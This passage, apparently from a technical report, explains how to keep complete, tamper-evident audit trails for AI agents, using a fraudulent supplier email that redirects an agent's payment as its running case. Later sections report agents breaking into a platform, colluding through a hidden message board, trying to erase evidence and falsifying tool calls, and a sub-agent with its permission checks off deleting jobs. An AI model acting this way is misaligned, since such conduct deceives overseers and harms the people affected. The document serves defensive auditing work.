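    └── payment software: transfer €48,200
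```

The investigator starts at the transfer and moves up to `send_payment`, then to the purchasing agent's run, and perhaps to the employee's request that started the run. The email isn't on this path because reading it didn't start the payment. The tree puts the two operations side by side under the same parent.

The order of the calls doesn't show what caused the payment either. The sub-agent was the last to finish before the payment, so an investigator who assumed that the latest step was the cause would suspect its reply. The database query came after the email, so a reader might reasonably assume that the agent used the newer account number. As Nian and colleagues point out, the trace, like the plain transcript, doesn't record what each step relied on.

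### Recording where data came from

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data or an action came from. PROV, a general model of provenance that W3C published in 2013, has three basic classes. An *entity* is a thing, such as an email or a payment instruction. An *activity* is something that happens over a period of time, such as a model call. An *agent* is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, so in PROV the term covers people and organisations as well as AI agents.

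PROV's relations point from a result back to its origins, which suits an investigator who starts from the harm:

| Relation | Connects | In the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Activity to entity | Model call → email, database result, "verified" |
| Was generated by | Entity to activity | Payment instruction → model call |
| Was derived from | Entity to entity | Account number in the instruction → email |
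| Was attributed to | Entity to agent | Email → supplier's mailbox |
| Acted on behalf of | Agent to agent | Sub-agent → purchasing agent |

The audit trail has to record derivation separately, because software can't deduce it from the other relations. The model call used the database result and generated the payment instruction, but the account number in the instruction didn't come from the database. The trail also has to record derivation for each argument, because a single link from the whole instruction to its sources wouldn't show that the amount came from the invoice and the account number from the lines below the signature.

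Software can often link an account number to its source by searching the model's input for the same digits. This works for distinctive values that the model copies exactly. It fails when the model rephrases a statement or calculates a total, and the result is ambiguous when the same value appears in several places.

With these links, the investigator can go back from the payment in four steps:

1. The transfer came from the `send_payment` call, which used an instruction naming the account ending 4471.
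2. A model call generated that instruction. Its input included the email, the database result and the sub-agent's reply.
3. The account number matches the one in the email. The database result contains a different one, ending 0926.
4. The email came from the supplier's mailbox, outside the company.

The links also show that the sub-agent relied only on the invoice and the purchase order for its "verified" result. The investigator can then follow the links forwards from the email to see whether other payments or saved notes contain the same number. But the trail ends at the mailbox, and only the supplier can establish that an intruder wrote the added lines.

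| Question | Call tree alone | With provenance links |
|---|---|---|
| Which run made the payment? | Run 7F3A | Run 7F3A |
| Where did the account number come from? | Can't tell | The email |
| What was "verified" based on? | Shows only which operations the sub-agent ran | The invoice and the purchase order |
| What else did the email affect? | Can't tell | Everything with a recorded link to it |
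| Would the agent have paid without the claim that purchasing had confirmed the change? | Can't tell | Can't tell |

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It treats each tool execution and each model call as an activity, and prompts and responses as entities. Once developers add a one-line marker to a tool's code and wrap the software that calls the model, the system captures inputs and outputs automatically.

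They designed it around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer of metal, an agent running on GPT-4o chooses a control setting based on its earlier decisions and scores from a physics simulation, so one bad choice can affect every later layer. A user can ask which prompt and response led to a surprising decision, trace the decision back to the original sensor data, or follow an error forwards to the layers it affected.

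In a preliminary evaluation, Souza and colleagues ran their queries on an imitation of the printer's workflow, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They showed that the queries work, but didn't measure whether the queries help people find causes faster or more reliably. Their data model also treats each prompt as a single object, so at the manufacturer, a link to the prompt would lead to a text containing both account numbers. The investigator would still have to find out which one the AI model had copied.

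### The chain of authority

Provenance shows where the account number came from, but an auditor will also ask who authorized the agent to act. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that can run from a user through an agent, a skill (an add-on that gives the agent a particular ability) and a tool to an outside service. In their example, one agent delegates a task to another, which uses a third-party skill to call a service that returns sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's call, an auditor can see which agent made the call but not who started the task. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of actions for which the record contains the full chain, and a company could calculate this share for its payments.

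PROV's "acted on behalf of" can represent each link in the chain, but the record should also include the task, its limits, the credential and when the credential expires. Suppose an accounts clerk asked the purchasing agent to pay the invoices due that week, and the agent gave the sub-agent permission only to read the invoice and the purchase order. The sub-agent then had no authority to approve a payee, whatever "verified" seemed to mean, and the clerk's request didn't include permission to change a supplier's bank details. An auditor who compares this chain with the provenance links can easily see the fault, because the account number came from a sender outside the chain.

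A trace can carry an identifier for the user who delegated authority to an agent. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability* proposes using `baggage` for this in agents that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers. A tool server several calls away could then log which user it was working for. But any service along the way can change `baggage`, which is ordinary text, so the logged identifier doesn't prove that the user gave permission. The identifier may also reach other companies, so it's better to use an internal number than a name.

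Proof that an agent had permission to act would not show who caused an outcome. Nian and colleagues note that research on authenticated delegation deals with who may act, but that tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely unsolved.

### When everything is connected

Any part of a model's input may have influenced its output, so the simplest way to avoid missing an influence is to link every output to everything in the input. In a run of 200 steps where each step's input contains all the earlier outputs, this creates 19,900 links. An investigator who followed them back from the last step would reach every earlier step without learning which ones mattered.

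*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses this problem for agents' saved memories. Suppose the purchasing agent had saved a note that the supplier's new account ended in 4471, and another run had used the note to make a payment a week later. A digital signature would correctly confirm that the company's own agent wrote the note, but would not link it to the email. To preserve that link, the system records each memory's *parents*, the items in the model's input when it wrote the memory, and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1.

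The paper compares three ways of setting the weight. The simplest gives every parent a weight of 1, which misses the fewest real influences but produces the most false ones. The second uses another model to score how much each parent influenced the memory. The third adds up the model's *attention*, the internal values that govern how strongly it draws on each part of the text, which requires access to the model's internals.

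The system labels data by source, from 0 for trusted material such as the user's own request to 3 for external material such as a fetched web page. A new memory *c* takes the least trusted label among its strongly linked parents:

trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }

Here *p* is a parent, *w* is the weight of its link and *τ* is a chosen threshold. If every link in the chain from an external source to a memory has a weight above *τ*, the memory keeps its untrusted label, however many times the agent has rewritten the text in between.

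A high threshold removes false links but can cut real ones too. In one scripted test, the weights began at 0.9 and fell by 30% at each step, reaching about 0.22 at the fifth. A threshold of 0.3 would lose the label by that step, and Ouyang and Hou recommend 0.10 or less for chains of that length. An attacker might also manipulate the scoring model into giving every parent a low weight, in which case the system treats the memory as trusted by default. A company can reverse that default if it will accept more false alarms.

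In scripted tests, the system stopped all three types of attack on an agent's memory, while signatures alone stopped only one. These tests fixed the weights in advance, so they are poor evidence that a scoring model would choose good weights. The tests with real models were small. In a deliberately vulnerable setup with six banking tasks, every attack succeeded with no defence or with signatures alone, and none succeeded with the source labels.

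Source labels are most useful when a rule applies them to individual arguments. Invoices always come from outside, so a rule against any payment influenced by external material would stop the manufacturer from paying its suppliers. In Ouyang and Hou's system, a rule can instead specify which sources may supply each argument. The manufacturer could accept the amount from an invoice but require the account number to come from the supplier database. Software could then block the payment to the account ending 4471, or replace the number with the one ending 0926. An auditor could also check afterwards whether the rule was followed, without needing to know what had influenced the model.

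### Rerunning the step without an input

Researchers can test whether an input affected a step by removing it and running the step again. Anthropic used a similar method, resampling, on its own incidents. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites AttriGuard, a system that replays runs this way to infer whether a tool call resulted from the user's intent or from untrusted material. Agent libOS itself records only structural links, such as which model call led to which tool call, and not what in the input caused the call.

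The influence of an input *i* on an action *A* is the difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(*A* | full input) − P(*A* | input without *i*)

Removing the claim that purchasing had confirmed the account change is more informative than removing the new account number from the email, because the agent couldn't pay into an account it had never seen. Suppose the agent pays into the new account in 18 of 20 reruns with the full input, in 5 of 20 without that claim, and in 17 of 20 without the sub-agent's "verified". The claim made a large difference of 65 percentage points, while the 5-point difference for "verified" could easily be chance.

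This method can also mislead. If the claim also appears in a summary of the email, removing one copy may change nothing, even though the claim was decisive. Two inputs may matter only in combination. Deleting text can also leave a gap that changes the model's behaviour for unrelated reasons. As with resampling, the company needs a complete record of the run. It must also use the same version of the model and replace the payment tool with a harmless copy, so that the test doesn't send more money.

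Testing 200 inputs one at a time, with 20 reruns each, takes 4,000 model calls, so investigators need a short list of inputs to test. They can draw this list from provenance links if the record shows how software established each link. A link based on matching digits deserves more confidence than one based on a model's judgement. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) has a model add links such as "uses" and "produces" to the captured records of a run, and treats those links as interpretation, separate from the records.

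## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

Provenance links and reruns are only as reliable as the records they depend on. If the database result has been lost from the log, an investigator at the manufacturer may conclude that the agent never saw the old account number. Whoever can write to a log can often damage it too, so the first design decision is who can write to it.

### Who writes the record

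An agent can keep its own log, for instance by ending each step with a note on what it did, but such a note has the same weakness as reasoning text. Logging software that runs beside the agent is better, but the agent may still be able to change or delete the log if it can run commands on the same machine, as most coding agents can. An agent that deletes files to free up disk space may delete the log too, without intending to hide anything.

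It's safer to put recorders outside the agent's environment, at the points where text and commands enter or leave it. One belongs in the software that calls the model, and another in a gateway that every tool call must pass through, which is how Aegis intercepts calls. The recorders use their own credentials, which the agent never receives, and the store accepts new entries from them but rejects changes and deletions.

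The recorder should send each entry off the machine as soon as it exists. Agents often run in a *container*, an isolated environment that software can create, reset or destroy in seconds, and a reset destroys any entries still waiting there. If the recorder sends its entries once a minute, a crash can destroy the last minute of entries, which are often the ones an investigator most wants to see. With the paired payment records in Sharif's draft, the manufacturer would know from an authorisation with no outcome that something interrupted the call, and that it should ask the bank whether the money moved.

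A recorder at the boundary still misses what happens inside a tool call. If the agent runs a script that makes 500 web requests, the gateway records one tool call. To see the requests, the company needs network logs from a machine that handles all outgoing traffic.

### Hash chains

Storing entries elsewhere protects them from the agent, but not from the people who run the store. Suppose an administrator at the manufacturer wants to hide the fact that the agent had the correct account number and ignored it. A *hash chain* makes such an edit detectable by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it:

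*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces before hashing them. Three entries from the purchasing run might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier database returned account ending 0926 | None | `8c1f` |
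| 2 | Payment rule 12 allowed the call | `8c1f` | `2ab7` |
| 3 | `send_payment`: €48,200.00 to account ending 4471 | `2ab7` | `e05d` |

The administrator changes 0926 to 4471 in the first entry. An auditor who recomputes its hash now gets, say, `71d0`, while the second entry still contains `8c1f`. The mismatch shows that someone altered the first entry or the link to it.

A careful administrator would also recompute the second and third hashes. The forged chain would then be consistent but end in a different hash, perhaps `93be`. Only someone who had kept the original final hash, `e05d`, could detect the edit. The company therefore has to send the latest hash, called the *head*, to a place the administrator can't reach, such as an outside accountant's system. It should also send the number of entries, so that nobody can cut off the end of the log without being noticed. If the company sends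 the head once a day, an administrator has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries undetected.

### Merkle trees and the proofs an auditor asks for

Checking a hash chain means working through it entry by entry, which is slow for a log with millions of entries and may expose records the auditor has no right to see. A *Merkle tree* avoids both problems by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs, until a single hash, the *root*, covers them all. With the same three entries, the tree has this shape:

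```
root = H(AB ‖ C)
├── AB = H(A ‖ B)
│   ├── A = hash of entry 1
│   └── B = hash of entry 2
└── C = hash of entry 3
```

An auditor can ask for two kinds of proof. The first, an *inclusion proof*, shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that the payment is there, the company hands over entry 3 and the hash AB, without revealing the first two entries. The auditor computes the hash C from entry 3, combines it with AB and compares the result with the root that the company published earlier.

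A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root, AB, when the log had two entries. The company now supplies C, and the auditor checks that AB and C together give the new root. If someone had altered entry 1 in the meantime, the saved AB and C would not give the new root, and finding a false C that did would be computationally infeasible.

The proofs stay small because each level of the tree adds only about one hash. For a million entries, an inclusion proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach worked out this approach for general logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Their design assumes that the log's operator may be dishonest and that auditors regularly ask the operator for proofs. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of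 data to prove that an event was present, while a simple hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, so few companies could reject the method as too slow.

Certificate Transparency applies the same proofs on a large scale. It is a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Site owners can use it to discover certificates issued for their sites without permission. Each log regularly signs and publishes its root. A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of a log and show each to a different auditor, with valid proofs for both. The auditors would discover this only by comparing their roots. A company with a private log can address the suspicion that it keeps two versions by sending every root to at least two outsiders who are free to compare them.

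When someone submits a certificate, the log also returns a receipt, which is a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time. If the log fails to do so, anyone who holds the receipt can later show it. A payment gateway could collect such receipts from the audit store and use them to detect dropped entries.

### What the proofs leave open

A valid proof shows that nobody has changed an entry since the company published the root, but not that the entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If the payment software had reported success for a transfer that failed, the log would preserve the false report.

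A proof also cannot reveal an event that was never recorded. Suppose an engineer switches the recorder off for ten minutes to fix a fault, and the agent makes two payments while it is off. The first entry after the interruption still contains the hash of the last entry before it, so every check passes even though the record is missing both payments.

Tamper-evident storage also can't stop an administrator with enough access from deleting the whole log. The outsiders' copies of the root would still prove that a log with a certain number of entries once existed. That may be enough to show misconduct, but it won't help anyone find the €48,200.

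### Finding gaps

The simplest way to detect missing entries is to number them. The gateway assigns each call the next number on arrival, before any later step can fail. If the store holds entries 41, 42 and 44, entry 43 is missing. The counter has to run outside the container, because a counter inside it would restart after a reset and reuse numbers.

A *heartbeat* is a short entry that the recorder sends at fixed intervals, say every 30 seconds, with the last sequence number it assigned. It reveals losses at the end of a run, which sequence numbers alone can't reveal because no later entry exposes the gap. It also distinguishes an agent that is waiting for a person's approval from a recorder that has crashed. But a recorder connected to the wrong system will still send regular heartbeats with a count of zero, so the company needs an alert for implausibly low counts as well as for heartbeats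 that stop.

When the recorder detects that it has lost data, for example because a message exceeded the size limit or the store was unreachable for half a minute, it should write a "not captured" entry that states what is missing, why, and for what period. Without this entry, a reviewer can't tell why a field is blank. If the reasoning text for a payment step is blank, the model may have written none, the model's provider may not disclose it, or someone may have turned off capture.

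All of these methods depend on the company's own recorder. Reconciliation adds a record that somebody else wrote. Each night, the manufacturer could compare the payments in its log with those on its bank statement, using the transfer references:

| Audit log | Bank statement | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Same payment | Nothing missing |
| No entry | Payment | The recorder missed a call, or someone paid by another route |
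| Payment | No entry | The transfer failed or is pending, or the log entry is false |
| Payment | Different amount or account | Software changed the request on the way, or one record is wrong |

Reconciliation works best for actions that leave a record at a bank, an email provider or a code repository. Searches and file reads leave fewer such records, but a company can at least compare the number of model calls in its log with the usage on the model provider's invoice. Reconciliation finds missing and false records, but not bad decisions that were recorded accurately. It wouldn't have flagged the castings payment, because the bank's record matches the log.

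### The records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they discovered they could leave messages in the cache of a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened between 7 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the condition of the evidence.

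The investigators eventually had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning text. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A selection like that tends to leave out agents that used the board for something else. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had built the datasets, it provided 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for the board's address, some of which were also in the first set. The investigators substantially revised their account as a result.

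Each transcript came with approximate start and end times, but individual actions had no timestamps. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. The estimates were good enough to plot activity hour by hour, but they would be less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first if the actions were seconds apart.

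A container reset returned an agent to an earlier state and removed its recent history from the transcript, but any messages it had posted stayed on the board. Most of the transcripts lacked a small amount of activity, partly because of resets, and an unknown share ended early. Some agents tried to trigger resets to get rid of evidence. METR found no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, but a successful attempt would have erased its own traces from the transcript. The investigators' confidence that none succeeded rests partly on the agents' long history of failed attempts.

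To estimate how much was missing, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. This is the reconciliation described above, with the board as the affected system's own record. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many of those agents' transcripts were incomplete, the investigators could read only a bit over 90% of the activity.

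Those are good figures for such a chaotic incident, but with a sample of only 100, a share near 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points in each direction. The check would also miss any agent that acted without posting to the board, as well as communication elsewhere, such as files that agents exchanged through outside services. METR believes that these other channels carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

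The board itself may also have been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator permissions on the machines that hosted the repository, which would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages. The investigators saw agents try this earlier without success and thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the copy, but they couldn't rule it out. A copy sent elsewhere each hour from 8 July, when the board began, would have shown whether this had happened.

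### Falsified tool calls

Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts. The agents believed, incorrectly, that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in about 7% of cases the investigators found falsified tool calls that misrepresented what had happened.

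All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise, and the steps that prepared the falsification were also visible in the transcripts. The count of 96 transcripts is probably too low, because the automated search missed some falsifications the investigators knew about. They acknowledge that more ambitious tampering might, by its nature, be impossible to detect from a transcript. They doubt that it occurred, because they would have expected to find cases of intermediate severity as well.

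A hash chain would not have exposed these falsifications, because the transcripts were unaltered copies of information that was already false. To catch a falsified call, an investigator has to compare it with a record outside the agent's control, such as the network traffic or the logs of the server that the agent contacted.

Keeping the record outside the agents' environment helped protect it from deletion. Some agents edited or deleted log files in their own containers, and several correctly concluded that those files were not the authoritative copy. The investigators found no case in which an agent had altered the authoritative transcript after the event.

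OpenAI stated that the transcripts it gave the investigators were unredacted. They noticed nothing to suggest otherwise, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and largely had to accept the statement. If OpenAI had kept the transcripts in a chain and deposited a root with an outsider each day in July, the investigators could have verified that the transcripts they received matched the ones OpenAI had stored at the time.

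The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI models. A later section discusses their reliability.

### One setting for blocking and recording

The agents at OpenAI attacked their own records, but a company can lose more evidence through an ordinary setting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed such a case, involving the filters meant to stop Claude models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and give feedback on them. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

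The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, the marks that the filters place on suspicious messages. According to the report, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". If flags had still been recorded, reviewers might have seen them arriving from traffic that should have been blocked, and someone could have asked why within days. Instead there were no flags to see, just as there would have been if nobody had misused the system.

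Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the conversations themselves. It had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

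This was a reasonable way to limit the damage, but a weaker safeguard than live recording, because it relied on a single model to judge which transcripts people should read and came up to eleven months late. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic now considers it more likely that other, similar problems exist without its knowledge. The company had published a risk assessment in February, while the gap was open, that did not consider these platforms. It has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low.

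*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) also describes an incident for which Anthropic had no stored conversations. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. People discovered the incident through the deletion. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

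### Recording must not depend on enforcement

The lesson from the contractor platforms is that no setting that relaxes enforcement should be able to stop the system from recording what enforcement would have caught. *Enforcement* means anything that can block or hold an action, such as a filter, a payment rule or a request for approval. People turn enforcement off for good reasons, including testing, emergencies and false alarms, and a record matters most at those times.

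The recorder should run before the enforcement step and have its own configuration and a different owner. If the manufacturer suspends payment rule 12 for an afternoon, each payment should still produce an entry, marked "rule suspended" and naming whoever suspended it. Marking the payment "allowed" would wrongly imply that software had checked the rule. Changing the recorder's settings should require a second person and also produce an entry.

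An engineering blog post with a similar name, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), recommends the same rule. It suggests that a separate service write a receipt with the task's identifier and the configuration version before any request goes ahead, and that software later compare the requests that entered the system with those that left it. It also recommends regular test probes, which are artificial inputs that a working filter is certain to flag. If a probe isn't flagged, the company should assume that the filter has failed. The post offers this as practical advice and doesn't report any trials, but a weekly probe would very probably have exposed the problem on the contractor platforms within a week.

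Probes would also suit other silent failures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that a misconfigured filter had failed to remove certain transcripts from its training data for several generations of models. No one noticed until the company investigated a recent model's behaviour.

Making the gateway depend on the recorder is often a good idea. If the recorder is down, the gateway can refuse any call that would move money, because a delayed payment usually does less harm than an untraceable one. Refusing calls that only read a product catalogue would be excessive, so the gateway can let those through and write a "not captured" entry once the recorder is back. The company should choose the policy for each tool in advance, since an engineer choosing during an outage will be under pressure to keep everything running.

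Activity can also be recorded without being monitored, even where monitoring depends on the records. thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that it excludes some internal uses from automated monitoring but still logs most of that traffic. An investigator can review unmonitored traffic later if it was logged.

### How long to keep the record

A company must keep records for at least the legal minimums described earlier, but it should also consider how long its failures take to discover. The problem on the contractor platforms lasted eleven months. If Anthropic had deleted those conversations after 30 days, its review could have covered only about the last month.

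According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. The company says this is how it caught several attacks that used a customer's stolen account or key. Customers who chose Anthropic because it would keep nothing may reasonably object, since an intruder can steal any conversation that is stored.

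The searchable records and the restricted content can have different retention periods, and the proofs need a tier of their own. The periods here are only illustrative:

| Tier | Contents | Kept for | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Times, identifiers, tool names, amounts, decisions | 13 months | Engineers and reviewers |
| Content | Full inputs, results and reasoning text | 90 days, or 13 months for runs that move money | Investigators with an open case |
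| Proof | Hashes, roots and notes of deletions | 7 years | Auditors |

The last tier needs little storage, since the hashes for a million entries take up about 32 megabytes. When an investigation begins, someone must be able to suspend deletion for every run that might be relevant, including runs by sub-agents.

### Redaction and access

Personal data tends to spread through a transcript. The email in the purchasing case includes the supplier's name, address and bank details, and perhaps a remark about an employee's illness. The model's input, its reasoning text and any notes it saves may all repeat these details. If the supplier's employee asks the manufacturer to delete the remark, the provenance links can help find the copies. But deleting text from an ordinary hash chain would break the chain, and the break would look the same as tampering.

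The solution is to keep the text out of the chain from the beginning, as Sharif's draft does. For each sensitive field, the software generates a random value *r*, joins it to the text *m*, and puts only the resulting hash in the chain:

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

The text and the random value go into the content store. To redact the field, the company deletes both and adds an entry stating who removed what, when and why. The chain still verifies, because *c* hasn't changed. The random value is necessary because people can guess short pieces of data. A date of birth has only about 40,000 plausible values, and a laptop could hash all of them and find the match almost instantly. If the data was hashed with a long random value that has since been deleted, nobody can test those guesses. A company may still need legal advice on whether the leftover hash counts as personal data.

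Hashing each field separately lets the manufacturer show an auditor the amount and account number of a payment while withholding the rest of the email. If the manufacturer also encrypts the content of each run with a separate key, destroying that key makes every copy of the content unreadable, including copies on backup tapes, without anyone having to search the tapes.

Crosby and Wallach's design lets the operator delete entire old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing the rule protects. A company might agree with its auditor to delete catalogue searches after 90 days but never payments. Without such a rule, an operator could easily use redaction to hide misconduct. A second person should approve each redaction, and neither the person making it nor the person approving it should be responsible for the agent whose record is being redacted.

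The recorder should remove passwords and access keys before it writes an entry, because anyone who reads the log could use them. It can record an identifier for the key instead, which is enough to show what authority the agent had.

An auditor may be allowed to read a full record but publish only part of it. OpenAI let investigators from METR read more than a thousand transcripts in full but, for intellectual property reasons, allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning text in the public version of their report. The private version had over 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest for the public version. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. An outside auditor can work under terms like these if it controls what the report says about omissions.

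Agents should have no access to the audit store, even to read it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked hard to find out how the scorer would judge them, and an agent with similar aims would benefit from a log that showed which actions the recorder missed. Anthropic took a similar precaution when it left specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public report, according to ai.rud.is, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Each time a person opens the content of a run, the store should also record their name and the case number in a chain of entries that they can't edit.

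## How sampling hides rare failures

A tamper-evident record is no help if it doesn't contain the run that went wrong. Companies whose agents complete many runs may store the full details of only some of them, and reviewers then read only some of the stored runs. People call both choices sampling, but storing a run takes disk space and creates a privacy risk, while reviewing one takes someone's time. If a company chooses the wrong runs to review, reviewers can go back to the other stored runs, but they can't recover the full details of a run the company never stored.

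Storing an agent's run usually costs less than paying someone to review it, so it makes sense to store far more runs than anyone will read. But the standard storage methods come from website tracing, where engineers had good reasons to discard most traces.

### Head sampling

In *head sampling*, software decides at the start of a trace whether to keep it. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google used it. The first production version of Google's system recorded an average of one request in 1,024, mainly for speed. A single web search could involve thousands of machines, and when Google traced every request on a search cluster, the average response took 16.3% longer. Tracing one request in 16 added about 2%, which was within the experiment's margin of error.

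Such a small sample was enough because Google's engineers were mostly looking for common patterns, such as a server that slowed down many searches. In a service with tens of thousands of requests a second, a pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times, so losing 99.9% of the examples does little harm. Sigelman and colleagues acknowledged that sampling at this rate could miss important events in quieter services. Google was therefore moving to *adaptive sampling*, which aims for a fixed number of traces per unit of time and so records a larger share of requests to quiet services.

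Neither reason for sampling so thinly applies well to agents. Recording barely delays an agent, as the Aegis measurements showed, and an agent failure can be serious even if it happens only ten times. If software keeps each run independently with probability *s*, and *k* runs are bad, the chance that it keeps none of the bad ones is:

P(none kept) = (1 − *s*)^*k*

Suppose that ten runs in a million send money to the wrong account:

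| Sampling rate | Runs kept, of a million | Chance of keeping none of the ten bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | About 980 | 99% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 90% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 35% |
| 26% | 260,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 0.1% |

At Google's original rate, there would have to be about 3,070 bad runs before the company had a 95% chance of keeping even one.

### Tail sampling and retroactive sampling

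In *tail sampling*, software records every trace and decides whether to keep each one after it finishes, when it can check for errors or delays. This takes more computing power because every machine has to send all its spans to a central collector, including those the collector then discards.

*The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposed *retroactive sampling*, an alternative that sends less data. Each machine writes its trace data to its own memory and sends it only if a trigger fires. Software on any machine fires the trigger when it detects a symptom, such as an error code or an unusually slow response. A coordinator then follows pointers left by the request to the other machines that handled it, and collects their data before they overwrite it.

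They compared the three methods on an imitation of a system with 93 services, modelled on traces from Alibaba, and marked a random 1% of requests as the ones worth catching. Head sampling at 1% caught about 1% of these. Tail sampling caught nearly all of them at 1,000 requests a second, but only 71% at 2,000 and 28% at 3,000, because machines dropped spans when the collector couldn't keep up. Hindsight, the retroactive system, caught at least 99% at every load and reduced the system's peak capacity by less than 3.5%. VictoriaMetrics (2026), which sells monitoring software, has since presented a version of retroactive sampling for OpenTelemetry and reports that it needs much less network traffic, processing and memory than tail sampling.

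| Method | When software decides | Main cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling | When the run starts | Very little | Most rare failures, however serious |
| Tail sampling | After the run finishes, or after a time limit | Sending and holding every trace | Failures that match no rule, and parts of traces under heavy load |
| Retroactive sampling | When a trigger fires | Memory on every machine | Failures with no detectable symptom, or with one that appears too late |

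Few companies start thousands of agent runs a second, so the load matters less for agents than the time limits do. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenTelemetry's tail sampler waits 30 seconds by default for a trace's spans to arrive, and Hindsight's default memory holds about a minute of data. Anthropic reports that the runs in which Claude models attacked real systems each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A tail sampler with the default setting would decide whether to keep the trace long before such a run ended. At the manufacturer, the first sign of a problem was a phone call three weeks after the payment. A company can still use the retroactive approach if it keeps the content of every run on disk for some months before deciding what to delete.

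### Failures that report success

Tail sampling and retroactive sampling both depend on a symptom that software can detect, and agent failures often produce no such symptom. *Sampling Bias in Agent Traces* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, gives a typical set of rules. It recommends keeping every trace that has an error or timeout, is unusually expensive (in the top 5% by token use, for example), or scores poorly with an automated judge.

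These rules are sensible, but they would probably have discarded the record of the castings payment. The run had no errors, and with just a database query, a price check and a payment, it was probably not among the most expensive 5%. An automated judge might have caught the problem if it had been instructed to compare the two account numbers. A judge that checked only whether the agent had completed the task would probably have given the run a high score, because the agent paid the invoice and every tool reported success.

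Rules of this kind also distort what a company learns from its archive. If software keeps only runs with errors or high costs, engineers who study the archive will conclude that all failures involve one or the other. They may spend months fixing timeouts while the agent keeps paying the wrong people.

A tail rule can instead test what the agent did. The manufacturer could keep every run in which the account number in a payment differed from the one in the supplier database. That would catch this failure, though not one that nobody has thought of yet. (The next section covers which of these matches should alert a person.)

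### Failures spread over several runs

Some failures involve more than one run. Suppose one run reads the intruder's email, another saves the new account number as a note, a third prepares the week's payments from the notes, and a fourth sends the money. If software samples each run independently at 10%, it has a 0.01% chance (0.1⁴) of keeping all four and about a 34% chance of keeping at least one. A reviewer is therefore far more likely to see only part of the failure than all of it. A reviewer who had only the fourth run would see an agent following a note written by the company's own software.

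For the same reason, sampling would have badly damaged the investigation of the agents' message board in the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had kept a random 10% of the transcripts, investigators would have had both the writer's transcript and a particular reader's transcript for a given message only 1% of the time.

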